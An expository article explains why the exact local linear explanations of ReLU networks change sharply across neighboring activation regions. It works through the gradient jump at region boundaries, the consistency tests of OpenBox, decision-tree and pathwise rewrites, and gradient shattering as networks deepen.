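# Instability of linear explanations across neighboring activation regions of ReLU networks

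## How a ReLU network becomes a different linear model in each region

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function has a single kink, at zero, and the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so the network is continuous and piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a very large number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

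A weighted sum is one of the easiest models to interpret, because each weight is the amount the output changes when its feature increases by one. For any input to a ReLU network, one can compute exactly which weighted sum applies and offer its weights as an explanation of the prediction. But an input a tiny distance away may lie in the next region, where the weights can have different sizes and opposite signs even though the two outputs are almost equal.

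### Units, patterns and regions

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to the total. The unit is on if the total is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of a network input x is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for x. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, label the region containing x with this pattern, written as a binary code with one digit per unit.

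An off unit sends out zero, which has the same effect as setting its row of the weight matrix to zero. So once the pattern is fixed, no nonlinearity remains. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this with one diagonal matrix per hidden layer, holding a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, bias vectors b1, b2 and b3, and on/off matrices D1 and D2. Its output is

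```
f(x) = W3 D2 ( W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2 ) + b3
```

and multiplying out the brackets gives

```
f(x) = V x + a
V = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1
a = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3
```

V and a define the local affine map. D1 and D2 depend on x only through the activation pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern share the same V and a. Further layers just make the product longer. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling fit the scheme because they are linear. The softmax that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities does not fit, so the linear formulas apply to the scores before it.

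A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. The input to a first-layer unit is an affine function of x (linear plus a constant), so the border between on and off is a hyperplane, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. Within each piece that these hyperplanes cut out, the inputs to second-layer units are also affine in x, but their weights differ from piece to piece, so a second-layer unit's border bends where it meets a first-layer border. Each region is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit. It is therefore convex, so the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it.

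A network with s hidden units has at most 2^s patterns. Lindsey (2026) obtains this bound in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* by building up the regions layer by layer. Many patterns never occur. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) give an example with two units whose inputs are x + y + 1 and x + y, where no point turns the second on while the first is off. Even so, the possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and they call listing them all "wildly impractical". Explaining one prediction doesn't require the list, because a single pass through the network gives the pattern, which determines V and a.

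### Reading the rows of V

Row i of V is the gradient of output i with respect to the input features. Analysts have long interpreted logistic regression models by their coefficients, and row i can be read the same way. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) compute the local affine maps in closed form with their OpenBox method and take the entries of row i as the "decision features" of class i.

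The gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when a feature changes. Multiplying each gradient entry by the value of its feature gives a different explanation, gradient times input, which measures how much of the output each feature contributes. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) treat these as two separate notions of importance and remark that for practical networks they nearly always pick out different features. For example, a pixel can contribute a lot to a score even if changing that pixel slightly has little effect on the score.

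People like gradient times input because its entries can add up to the output. Their sum is V x and the output is V x + a, so the two are equal whenever a is zero, as it is in a network without biases. Srinivas and Fleuret derive this from scaling, since multiplying the input of such a network by a positive k multiplies the output by k. With biases, the sum leaves out a, which can be the entire output. One of their examples is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the unit is off, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign zero to the only feature.

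The constant also carries information in trained image classifiers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that a model using only its bias term still exceeded 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where guessing would give about 1%. A linear model of D features has D + 1 numbers, counting the constant, but an explanation with one number per feature has only D. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to prove that, in general, no saliency map (an image of how strongly each pixel counts) can both stay the same throughout a region and allow the output to be recovered from the map.

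The adding-up property is still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) relies on it to compute attribution scores inside language models, after modifying the models so that some of their components are exactly linear. Other components multiply two linear functions of the same input, so gradient times input gives twice the output. For x times x, the gradient is 2x, and 2x times x is double the output. The paper corrects this by halving the gradient at those multiplications.

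### What changes at a boundary

Neighboring regions normally differ in the state of one unit. Kim and Kim (2018), in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks*, prove this for regions where the output does not always equal the final bias, under a regularity condition that holds when the weights and biases are drawn independently from continuous distributions. Suppose an input crosses the boundary where unit j switches on, and every other unit keeps its state.

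Write z_j(x) for the input of unit j. Near the crossing it is one and the same affine function of x on both sides, because no unit in the layers below has changed. On the off side unit j sends 0 upward, and on the on side it sends z_j(x). The layers above apply a fixed linear map to whatever arrives. Let c_j be the weight with which the output of unit j reaches the output of the network. To compute it, multiply the weights along each path from unit j to the output, drop the paths that run through an off unit, and add up the rest. If f_off and f_on are the affine formulas of the two regions, then

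```
f_on(x)  = f_off(x) + c_j z_j(x)
∇f_on    = ∇f_off   + c_j ∇z_j
```

The slope jump is c_j ∇z_j, the weight of unit j times the gradient of its input.

On the boundary z_j is zero, so the two formulas agree and the output is continuous. Moving along the boundary keeps z_j at zero, so ∇z_j has no component in that direction and the slopes along the boundary also agree. Only the slope across the boundary changes. It changes by |c_j| times the length of ∇z_j, and continuity does not limit the size of this change. Multiplying the outgoing weights of unit j by a thousand makes the jump a thousand times larger without moving the boundary.

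Lindsey derives the same form without looking at the units. Two affine functions that agree on a hyperplane can only differ by a multiple of the affine function that vanishes there, so the gradient of any continuous piecewise linear function jumps perpendicular to the boundary it crosses. With several outputs, the multiple becomes a column of numbers, one per output. The change in V is that column times the row ∇z_j, a rank-one matrix, so each row of V changes by a multiple of ∇z_j.

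In a classifier, one crossing therefore changes the explanations of all classes by the same pattern over the features, with a strength and sign that vary by class. In the special case where unit j reaches every class score with equal weight, switching it on changes the gradient of every score but not the differences between scores. The softmax depends only on those differences, so the switch has no effect on the probabilities.

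Some boundaries separate activation patterns that share one linear function. This happens at unit j's boundary when every path from the unit to the output passes through an off unit, which makes c_j zero. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions the case where a whole layer is off. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) uses a separate term, "complete linear region", for the largest connected set of inputs over which the derivatives stay the same.

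The jumps cannot all be zero, though, unless the network is a linear model. Lindsey proves that two continuous piecewise linear functions with identical jumps across every boundary differ only by an affine function, so the slope jumps account for all of the network's nonlinearity. Any network that does better than linear regression therefore has some jumps, and its linear explanations change where they occur.

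### A network with two hidden units

Consider the network

```
f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

for positive inputs. The first unit is then always on. The second is on when x1 is larger than x2, so the only boundary is the diagonal x1 = x2. Here are two inputs on either side of it.

| Input | Second unit | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.01) | off | 2.01 | (1, 1) | (1.00, 1.01) |
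| (1.01, 1.00) | on | 1.97 | (−3, 5) | (−3.03, 5.00) |

The second unit has output weight −4, and its input x1 − x2 has gradient (1, −1), so by the jump formula the network's gradient changes by (−4, 4), from (1, 1) to (−3, 5). The slope along the diagonal, in the direction (1, 1), is 2 on both sides, but the slope across it, in the direction (1, −1), changes from 0 to −8. Because the network has no biases, gradient times input adds up to the output in both rows (1.00 + 1.01 = 2.01 and −3.03 + 5.00 = 1.97).

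The two inputs are 0.014 apart and their outputs differ by 2%. Someone who saw only the first explanation would conclude that both features raise the output about equally, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that the first feature strongly lowers it. Both explanations are correct. At (1.01, 1.00), a tiny increase in x1 lowers the output by three times as much.

A linear explanation can fail a short distance from the point where it was computed. If x1 rises from 1.00 to 1.10 while x2 stays at 1.01, the gradient (1, 1) at the starting point predicts an output of 2.11, but the network outputs 2.11 − 4 × 0.09 = 1.75. The gradient is correct for the first 0.01 of the increase and has the wrong sign for x1 over the remaining 0.09.

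### How near the boundary is, and how large the jump

The example involves two quantities that can vary independently. The first is the region margin, the distance from an input x to the nearest boundary of its linear region. Inside a region, the input z_j to each unit j is an affine function of x, so the distance to the hyperplane where unit j would switch is |z_j(x)| divided by the length of ∇z_j. Lee and colleagues show that the margin is the smallest of these distances over all hidden units, and train networks to make it larger. For both inputs in the table, the margin is 0.01/√2, about 0.007.

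The other quantity is the size of the jump in the gradient across that boundary, here 4√2, or about 5.7. Replacing the 4 in the network with 400 leaves the margin at 0.007 but changes the gradient at the second input to (−399, 401). Replacing ReLU(x1 − x2) with ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) leaves the jump unchanged but puts the boundary about a hundred times as far from the first input.

Past the boundary, the network's output differs from the old formula by c_j z_j(x), which is the size of the gradient jump times the distance beyond the boundary (5.7 × 0.007 = 0.04, the shortfall in the table). A single large jump therefore leaves the output nearly unchanged only close to the boundary. Over a longer stretch, the gradient can swing widely while the output stays flat only if the input crosses more boundaries whose jumps cancel the earlier ones. A network with many units has enough boundaries for this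 to happen.

Some evidence suggests that jumps are larger at boundaries where a unit in the last hidden layer switches than at those from the second layer. Kim and Kim trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and drew straight lines between 100 random pairs of images, each pair a 4 and a 9. Along each line, they tracked the difference between the scores for 9 and 4, and recorded each kink and the layer of the unit that had switched. Across three networks, with 50, 100 and 150 units in the last hidden layer, that layer produced only 3 to 7% of the kinks, while the second layer produced nearly half. The average change of slope at the last layer's kinks was about four to nine times the average at the second layer's.

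Their theorem for random weights is consistent with this, showing that as the layers widen, the largest jumps come from the layer with the fewest units. Intuitively, a narrower layer has more paths running through each unit, and c_j ∇z_j is a sum over those paths. The measurement covers only small networks and records only the slope along each line, and the midpoint of a line from a 4 to a 9 is a blend that no one would write. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, the nearest boundary will often have a small jump, so a margin that treats all boundaries alike can mislead about how unstable an explanation is.

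Black and colleagues expected nearby regions to have similar affine maps, and so similar meanings. The jump formula allows this but does not guarantee it, because the similarity depends on the trained weights. Ordinary robustness does not show whether nearby maps are similar either. As Lee and colleagues point out, an adversarial example is a small change to the input that changes the predicted output, whereas a gradient may be large but stable, or unstable where the output hardly changes.

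In every ReLU network, the local affine map is exact, meaning that it gives the same output as the network at the input in question. This does not guarantee stability, the property that similar inputs receive similar explanations, which has to be measured in trained networks around realistic inputs. Without stability, an explanation can be exact in one region and contradicted by the explanation in the next, which raises the question of how useful it is.

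## The OpenBox test of exactness and consistency

Chu and colleagues measured stability in their work on OpenBox, a method they use to compute local affine maps. They require any model meant to explain a network to be exact, by which they mean mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, their word for stable.

### A guarantee that stops at the boundary

OpenBox replaces the network with a list of linear classifiers. It runs each training input through the network and records its activation pattern. If the pattern is new, OpenBox computes the local affine map and stores it with the inequalities that bound the region. The list needs only the regions that contain data, and OpenBox adds an entry when an input falls in an unlisted region. To explain a prediction, one looks up the input's region and reads the weights. The inequalities explain why the input belongs to that region,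 since each compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

OpenBox's list of linear classifiers is equivalent to the network, so its outputs are exact. In their abstract, Chu and colleagues promise an interpretation that is both exact and consistent, but they show only that it is "group-wise consistent", because all inputs in one region share a classifier. Inputs on either side of a boundary can still get very different weights, so similar inputs are guaranteed similar interpretations only if they share a region.

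A later method, OpenAPI, has the same limit. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) applies the method to models that a user can query but not open. With d features, the log ratio of two class probabilities is a linear function with d + 1 unknown numbers. OpenAPI queries the model at the input and at d + 1 random points in a small box around it, which gives one more equation than unknowns. If a single solution fits all the equations, it is the exact local function with probability 1. Otherwise, OpenAPI halves the box and tries again. It always finished within 20 rounds in the experiments, but near a boundary the box may have to be arbitrarily small. OpenAPI returns the weights and the final box size, which gives the user a rough idea of how far the weights apply.

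### Each image and its nearest neighbor

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The pairs were ankle boots and bags, and coats and pullovers, with 4,000 training images per class. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and 2 outputs. The networks' test accuracy was 99.9% on boots and bags and 86.8% on coats and pullovers. Logistic regression reached 99.7% and 83.9%, so the first task was almost linear.

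Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which samples random points near an input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there and uses that model's weights as the explanation. LIME was too slow to process the full test sets within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 test images per pair. On exactness, OpenBox reproduced the network's predicted probabilities on every image. LIME's linear models came close on boots and bags but were far off on coats and pullovers. Some of their predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

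For consistency, they found each image's nearest neighbor by Euclidean distance and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. This is 1 if the weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. (The gradients (1, 1) and (−3, 5) from the two-unit network above have a cosine similarity of 0.24.)

OpenBox scored a similarity of exactly 1 on about half the images. Chu and colleagues plot the scores for all the images from highest to lowest, but give no average or minimum. In the text they say only that the similarity is not always 1, because an image and its neighbor may lie in different regions. The main result is therefore how often the guarantee applied, and the paper reports little about how similar the explanations were when it did not.

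About half the images had a neighbor with different weights, which is a high share considering how few regions there were. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 activation patterns, but OpenBox found only 78 in use for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. On average, each region held about 100 training images for boots and bags and about 350 for coats and pullovers.

Some features of the test exaggerate the instability, and others understate it. The neighbors apparently came from the same 600 images, so an image's nearest neighbor may be a rather different bag. A larger pool would supply closer neighbors, which would fall in the same activation region more often. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a gradient that triples in length across a boundary without changing direction still scores 1. The networks also have a small first layer. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the same eight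 rows of first-layer weights, so explanations over 784 pixels can vary in at most eight independent directions, whereas a wider first layer would allow more.

Chu and colleagues report that LIME's similarity was significantly lower than OpenBox's "on all instances". But they sorted the two curves separately, so a given position on the horizontal axis stands for a different image on each curve, and the plot cannot show that LIME did worse on every image. LIME also draws new random points for each image, so some of its inconsistency is probably sampling noise, which OpenBox avoids by computing the weights directly. OpenBox could therefore score higher than LIME even if the slopes change a lot between regions.

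### What happens with more units

Larger networks have more boundaries between an input and its neighbor. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average number of regions along a fixed line through input space grows linearly with the number of units. Sattelberg and colleagues cite this as a result about networks with random initial weights. If it roughly holds after training, a network with 10,000 units has about a thousand times as many boundaries between two images as one with 10 units, and the chance that neighbors share a region becomes negligible.

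Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, counted regions in somewhat larger networks. Their "unwrapping" is essentially the OpenBox list with added plots and diagnostics. The table compares their counts with those from OpenBox.

| Data | Counted by | Hidden units | Training examples | Regions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots and bags | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 8,000 | 78 |
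| Coats and pullovers | Chu and colleagues | 10 | 8,000 | 23 |
| Boston house prices | Sudjianto and colleagues | 40 | about 400 | 155 |
| Two concentric circles | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | 1,600 | 530 |
| FICO credit applications | Sudjianto and colleagues | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 |

In the credit data there is almost one region per applicant, so at least 88% of applicants must be alone in theirs. Consistency within a region then means little more than that each applicant's explanation agrees with itself. Sudjianto and colleagues regard the linear models of such tiny regions as unreliable. They also describe "inconsistent slopes among local regions" in features whose weights are large and positive in some regions and large and negative in others.

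But a count of regions doesn't show how much neighboring regions disagree. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the local affine maps of their networks and kept much of the accuracy, which suggests that many of the maps were redundant. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that nearby regions become more similar as networks grow past the size at which overfitting is worst. So in a large network, we should expect almost no neighbors to have identical explanations, but their typical similarity could be high or low.

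Sudjianto and colleagues address this instability by merging regions. They group linear models that have similar weights and lie close together, fold groups with too few examples into a larger neighbor, and fit a new linear model to the data in each group. On the credit data, this usually left only one or two groups, whereas the original networks had a separate explanation for nearly every applicant. The merged models predicted as well as the original networks. Their average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks.

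The refitted models no longer reproduce the network exactly. On the circles data, merging lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. The second feature's weight still had opposite signs in the two largest merged regions (4.1 and −3.5, both statistically significant). No single sign could be right everywhere, because getting inside a circle requires moving up from below its center and down from above it.

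Their home-lending network contains a similar reversal. After merging, a longer prediction horizon lowered the predicted chance of default for borrowers with poor credit and raised it for those with good credit. Sudjianto and colleagues consider this consistent with credit theory, since a borrower with poor credit who has kept paying for a long time is less likely to default than before. A change of sign between regions can therefore be a real feature of the problem. It is suspicious when the sign changes back and forth between inputs that have no meaningful differences.

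### A decision tree with the same leaves

Several papers rewrite the network as a decision tree, which people usually find easier to follow. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) builds one whose root tests whether the first hidden unit is on, with each following level testing the next unit in the layer. The results give the activation pattern so far, which determines the weights for the next layer's tests as functions of the original input. Each path ends in a leaf that holds the local affine map for its pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree, which gives the same output as the network on every input.

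The tree and the network are equal as functions, so they have equal slopes. Aytekin's smallest example shows what this means in practice. He trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. (It uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.3 and so is also piecewise linear.) The tree has 16 leaves, and once he removes the impossible combinations five remain:

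| Range of x | Formula in the leaf |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Between x = 0.10 and x = 0.12, the output changes by less than 0.005, but the slope goes from −1.00 to 2.37. The true slope of x² there is about 0.2. The true slope rises steadily with x, whereas the slope in the leaves rises to 2.37, falls to 0.55 and rises again. Each leaf describes the network exactly, but anyone who used the middle leaf to learn how y depends on x would overestimate the slope several times over.

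Aytekin calls the interpretation of this network straightforward, and it is, because the network has one feature and five leaves, which a reader can look at all at once. Larger networks are harder to interpret. Before pruning, a first layer of 64 units produces 2^64 branches, which he calls intractable, and when there are many features, each test is a weighted sum of all the features. The path to a leaf shows which conditions would have to change for another formula to apply, as do the boundary inequalities in OpenBox.

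Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, start instead from the gradient, which is constant within each region. They use such derivatives to build networks whose outputs are also constant in each region, and prove that these networks are equivalent to decision trees. In this view, a gradient explanation behaves like the output of a tree with a fixed value in each leaf.

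### Explaining by a path through the network

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, blame the inconsistency on using every active unit. They build the explanation from a path, a connected subset of the hidden units, and choose units that raise the score of the class they want to explain relative to the other classes. Their worked example is the network

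```
f(x1, x2) = ReLU( ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 ) − 1
```

which predicts the positive class when f is above zero. At (1, 4) both first-layer units are on, with values 3 and 1, and f is 3. The local formula is 5 − 2x1, so the gradient is (−2, 0).

Lim and colleagues split this into two paths. The first unit alone gives 1 − x1 + x2, which equals 4 and predicts the positive class. The second alone gives 5 − x1 − x2, which they describe as predicting the negative class. However, this formula equals 0 at this point, so the input lies on its decision boundary. In their view, the full gradient therefore combines conflicting evidence, so they explain the positive prediction by the first path alone, with weights (−1, 1).

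This does make the explanation more stable. Suppose x1 is 1 and x2 rises from 2.9 to 3.1. The second unit switches on, and the full gradient jumps from (−1, 1) to (−2, 0), while the path explanation stays at (−1, 1). But the path explanation is correct only below the boundary. At (1, 4), raising x2 by 0.5 leaves the output at 3 because the two first-layer units rise together and cancel, while the path weights predict an increase of 0.5. The path formula also gives 4 where the network gives 3. In effect, the method takes the exact explanation for the region below the boundary and applies it above, where it is false. The network's gradient still changes at the boundary, but the explanation leaves out the unit that causes the change.

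Choosing which units to keep can also create new jumps in the explanation. The method keeps up to a fixed number of units per layer, ranked by an importance score that depends on the input. For example, f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) has gradient (1, 1) whenever both inputs are positive, so the ordinary explanation is stable there. If the method keeps one unit, the path explanation is (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01) but (1, 0) at (1.01, 1.00), because the higher-scoring unit changes even though neither unit switches on or off.

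Lim and colleagues tested the method mainly on VGG-16, a standard image network, with ten classes of photographs. They added pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the class score rose, then removed them and measured how fast it fell. Their method had the best insertion score of the seven methods compared, 0.936 against 0.883 for gradient times input. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.179, behind two other methods. These results support the claim that the chosen pixels matter to the prediction. They don't show whether similar images get similar explanations, which the nearest-neighbor test measured.

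Paths are more useful when one reports all of them. In the worked example, the weights (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to the exact gradient (−2, 0). A reader who sees both can tell that x2 has no effect at (1, 4) because two opposite effects cancel, and that one of those effects disappears once x1 + x2 drops below 4.

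## How gradients lose their correlation as networks deepen

The OpenBox networks had two hidden layers. With more layers, the gradients at two inputs can become less correlated, even if the inputs are close and the outputs nearly equal. Researchers call this gradient shattering. It happens because each layer acts on the output of the one before, and a small network built by hand shows the mechanism without randomness.

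### A tiny ripple with steep slopes

The building block is the tent map,

```
T(x) = ReLU( 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) )
```

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its output also lies between 0 and 1, so one can feed it into a second copy. While x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first copy covers the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the second copy rise and fall once. The same happens again while x goes from 1/2 to 1. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves that k copies in a row have 2^(k−1) peaks. The slope of each copy is 2 or −2, and by the chain rule the slopes multiply. Ten copies need only 30 units and have 512 peaks, which makes 1,024 linear pieces with slope 1,024 or −1,024. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of copies, while the number of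 pieces grows exponentially.

Call the ten copies T10, and add a hundredth of their output to x:

```
f(x) = x + 0.01 T10(x)
```

One extra unit per layer, active for every positive x, can carry x to the output, so the network can compute f(x) = x + 0.01·T10(x). Because T10 stays between 0 and 1, f(x) is never more than 0.01 away from x. But its slope alternates between 1 + 10.24 = 11.24 and 1 − 10.24 = −9.24 every 1/1,024. At x = 0.300 the output is 0.308 and the slope is −9.24. At x = 0.301 the output is 0.303 and the slope is 11.24. Someone who reads the slope at 0.300 as an explanation would conclude that raising x strongly lowers the output, which is true only for the next 0.0008.

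The ripple can shrink from 0.01 to about 0.00001 without changing the slopes of f, because ten more copies multiply the slopes by another 1,024. Close outputs limit only the average slope over longer distances. Between two points 0.1 apart, the average slope of f must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so averaging gradients over many regions is a natural remedy.

Telgarsky built the tent network to show what depth can achieve. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one kink, so a network needs 1,023 units to produce 1,024 pieces. His main theorem gives functions that a network with about k³ layers computes exactly, but that networks with k layers need on the order of 2^k units even to approximate. Here the ripple is so small that the one-unit network ReLU(x) matches f to within 0.01 on the whole interval, and a test of accuracy would hardly distinguish the two. The extra depth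 barely changes the output but produces nearly all of the gradient.

A trained network is unlikely to contain this exact ripple, because it depends on ten identical copies with carefully chosen weights. But random weights are enough to produce an irregular version of it.

### From brown noise to white noise

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied gradients in untrained networks. To make the gradients easy to see, they used a network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

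With one hidden layer, the slope resembled brown noise, the track of a random walk. This follows from the jump formula. In the version of the network that Balduzzi and colleagues analyze, the input to each unit is x minus that unit's bias, so the units switch on one after another as x increases, and each adds its random output weight to the slope. The slope at x is the sum of the weights added so far. Two nearby inputs share almost all the terms of this sum, so their slopes are similar, and a linear explanation changes gradually even though it changes at many boundaries. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the slope, suitably rescaled, converges to Brownian motion as the layer widens.

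With 24 layers, the slope resembled white noise, as its value at one grid point gave no indication of its value at the next. The 24-layer network also used mean-centering, which keeps each unit's average input at zero. Whether a gradient looks like white noise depends on the grid spacing, because the slope is constant inside each region and a fine enough grid would show flat steps. In the 24-layer network, slopes at points 0.016 apart already looked uncorrelated.

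### Counting the paths that two inputs share

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the whitening with a theorem about random weights. They consider a network with N units in every layer and a unit n that is L layers below the output. As in the jump formula, the gradient with respect to n is a sum over the active paths from n to the output, meaning the paths on which every unit is on. The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks that keeps gradients from growing or shrinking with depth.

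The theorem concerns the covariance of this gradient at two inputs, which is the expected product of the two gradients over random draws of the weights. Each gradient is a sum over paths, so their product has one term for every pair of paths. Two different paths differ in at least one weight, and that weight has mean zero, so their term averages to zero. A path paired with itself contributes (2/N)^L, the expected square of the product of its L weights. The covariance is therefore (2/N)^L times the number of paths active at both inputs.

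To count the paths, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the two inputs are "typical", which means that in every layer half the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. This is what coin flips would give. Then

```
paths active at one input:    (N/2)^L
paths active at both inputs:  (N/4)^L

variance    = (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1
covariance  = (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L
```

For example, a network with 2 layers of 4 units has 16 paths. Each of the two inputs turns on 2 units per layer, so 4 paths are active for each input. Only 1 unit per layer is on for both inputs, so they share 1 active path. Each path has variance (1/2)² = 1/4, so the gradient at each input has variance 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the covariance between the two gradients is 1/4.

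Since the variance is 1, the covariance equals the correlation, which is 0.03 after 5 layers and 0.001 after 10. In a wide network with many input features, the cosine similarity between the two gradient vectors should be close to this correlation. Chu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare neighboring images. A similarity near zero means that the explanation at one input cannot be used to predict the explanation at the other.

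The calculation takes the activation patterns as given, although in a real network the same random weights also determine which units are on. Balduzzi and colleagues present it as a simplified model and expect the exponential decay to be more robust to changes in the setup than the exact numbers. They checked the assumption on 100 untrained networks with 100 units per layer. It held on average when the networks used batch normalization, which gives each unit's input mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. Without batch normalization, the share of units on for both inputs rose with depth.

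### Inputs that are close together

Two typical inputs, such as images of a truck and a frog, differ in the state of half of all units. One would not expect their explanations to agree even in a very stable model. Stability concerns nearby inputs, which have far more than a quarter of the units active in common.

The same counting works for any share. If half the units are on for each input and a share p of them is on for both, then (pN)^L paths are active at both inputs, and the correlation is

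```
(pN)^L × (2/N)^L = (2p)^L
```

Balduzzi and colleagues treat only p = 1/4, so this formula is not in their paper. It is a simple extension of their arithmetic and relies on the same assumptions. If p varies from layer to layer, the power becomes the product of the layers' values of 2p.

If d is the share of units whose state differs between the two inputs, then 2p = 1 − d and the correlation is (1 − d)^L. This is the fraction of the paths active at the first input that are still active at the second, because a path stays active only if none of its L units has switched off.

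| Share of units that differ | Share on for both (p) | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (typical pair) | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.2% | 0.499 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Gradients at nearby inputs lose their correlation much more slowly than gradients at typical pairs of inputs, but at 50 layers, even a pair that agrees on 98% of the units has a gradient correlation of only 0.36. With 200 units per layer, this pair differs in 4 of them. Each difference may change the gradient only slightly, but in a deep network most paths pass through at least one of the units that differ.

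In every pair in the table, the two inputs lie in different regions, yet the correlations range from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The correlation depends on the number of switches along a path through the network, which is roughly d times L. When this number is well below one, two inputs can have different activation patterns and still receive similar explanations.

### Skip connections and batch normalization

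Balduzzi and colleagues asked why very deep residual networks are so much easier to train than plain ones of similar depth. A residual network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only computes a correction.

A skip connection lets every path bypass a layer's units, whatever the input. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 1 + 1, with one part from the skip connection and one from the units. It multiplies the covariance by 1 + 1/2, because a typical pair of inputs shares only half of its active paths through the units. Over L layers the variance is 2^L, the covariance is (3/2)^L and the correlation is (3/4)^L, which decays more slowly than 1/2^L but still exponentially. Rescaling the layers stops the variance from exploding but does not improve the correlation.

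Adding batch normalization to a residual network changes the form of the decay. The variance of the signal on the skip connections builds up from layer to layer, and normalization divides the signal by its standard deviation before it enters the units. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount to the variance, which is about l at layer l. This means that layer l multiplies the gradient variance by 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). Over all L layers, the variance grows to L and the covariance to roughly √L, so the correlation is about 1/√L. When such a network is deep, most of its layers change the gradient only slightly relative to its size.

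Designers often multiply each layer's output by a small number β before adding it to the skip connection. The correlation is then about 1/(β√L), provided β²L is much larger than 1. For β = 0.1 and L = 100, β²L is only 1, and the approximation gives a correlation of 1, but the exact products behind the theorem give 0.7. The table shows the correlation for two typical inputs, computed from the formulas and from the exact products.

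| Network | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | 0 |
| Skip connections | 0.06 | 0 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.7 |

In a plain network, batch normalization makes gradients less correlated. Balduzzi and colleagues examined untrained networks and found that, without normalization, each unit in layer 50 was either on for all inputs or off for all inputs. A unit that is always on is a linear function, and one that is always off contributes nothing, so two inputs activate nearly the same units and their gradients stay similar. With normalization, most units switch on for about half the inputs. The network then uses its nonlinearity more, and the correlation between its gradients falls to 1/2^L at depth L.

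High gradient correlation also has a drawback, because it comes from making the network closer to linear. Balduzzi and colleagues analyze a variant in which each layer mixes its input and its own output with fixed weights. If the squared weight on the output is 1/L, where L is the number of layers, the correlation tends to 1/√e, about 0.61, as the network deepens. But each layer also comes closer to copying its input. A small β works in the same way.

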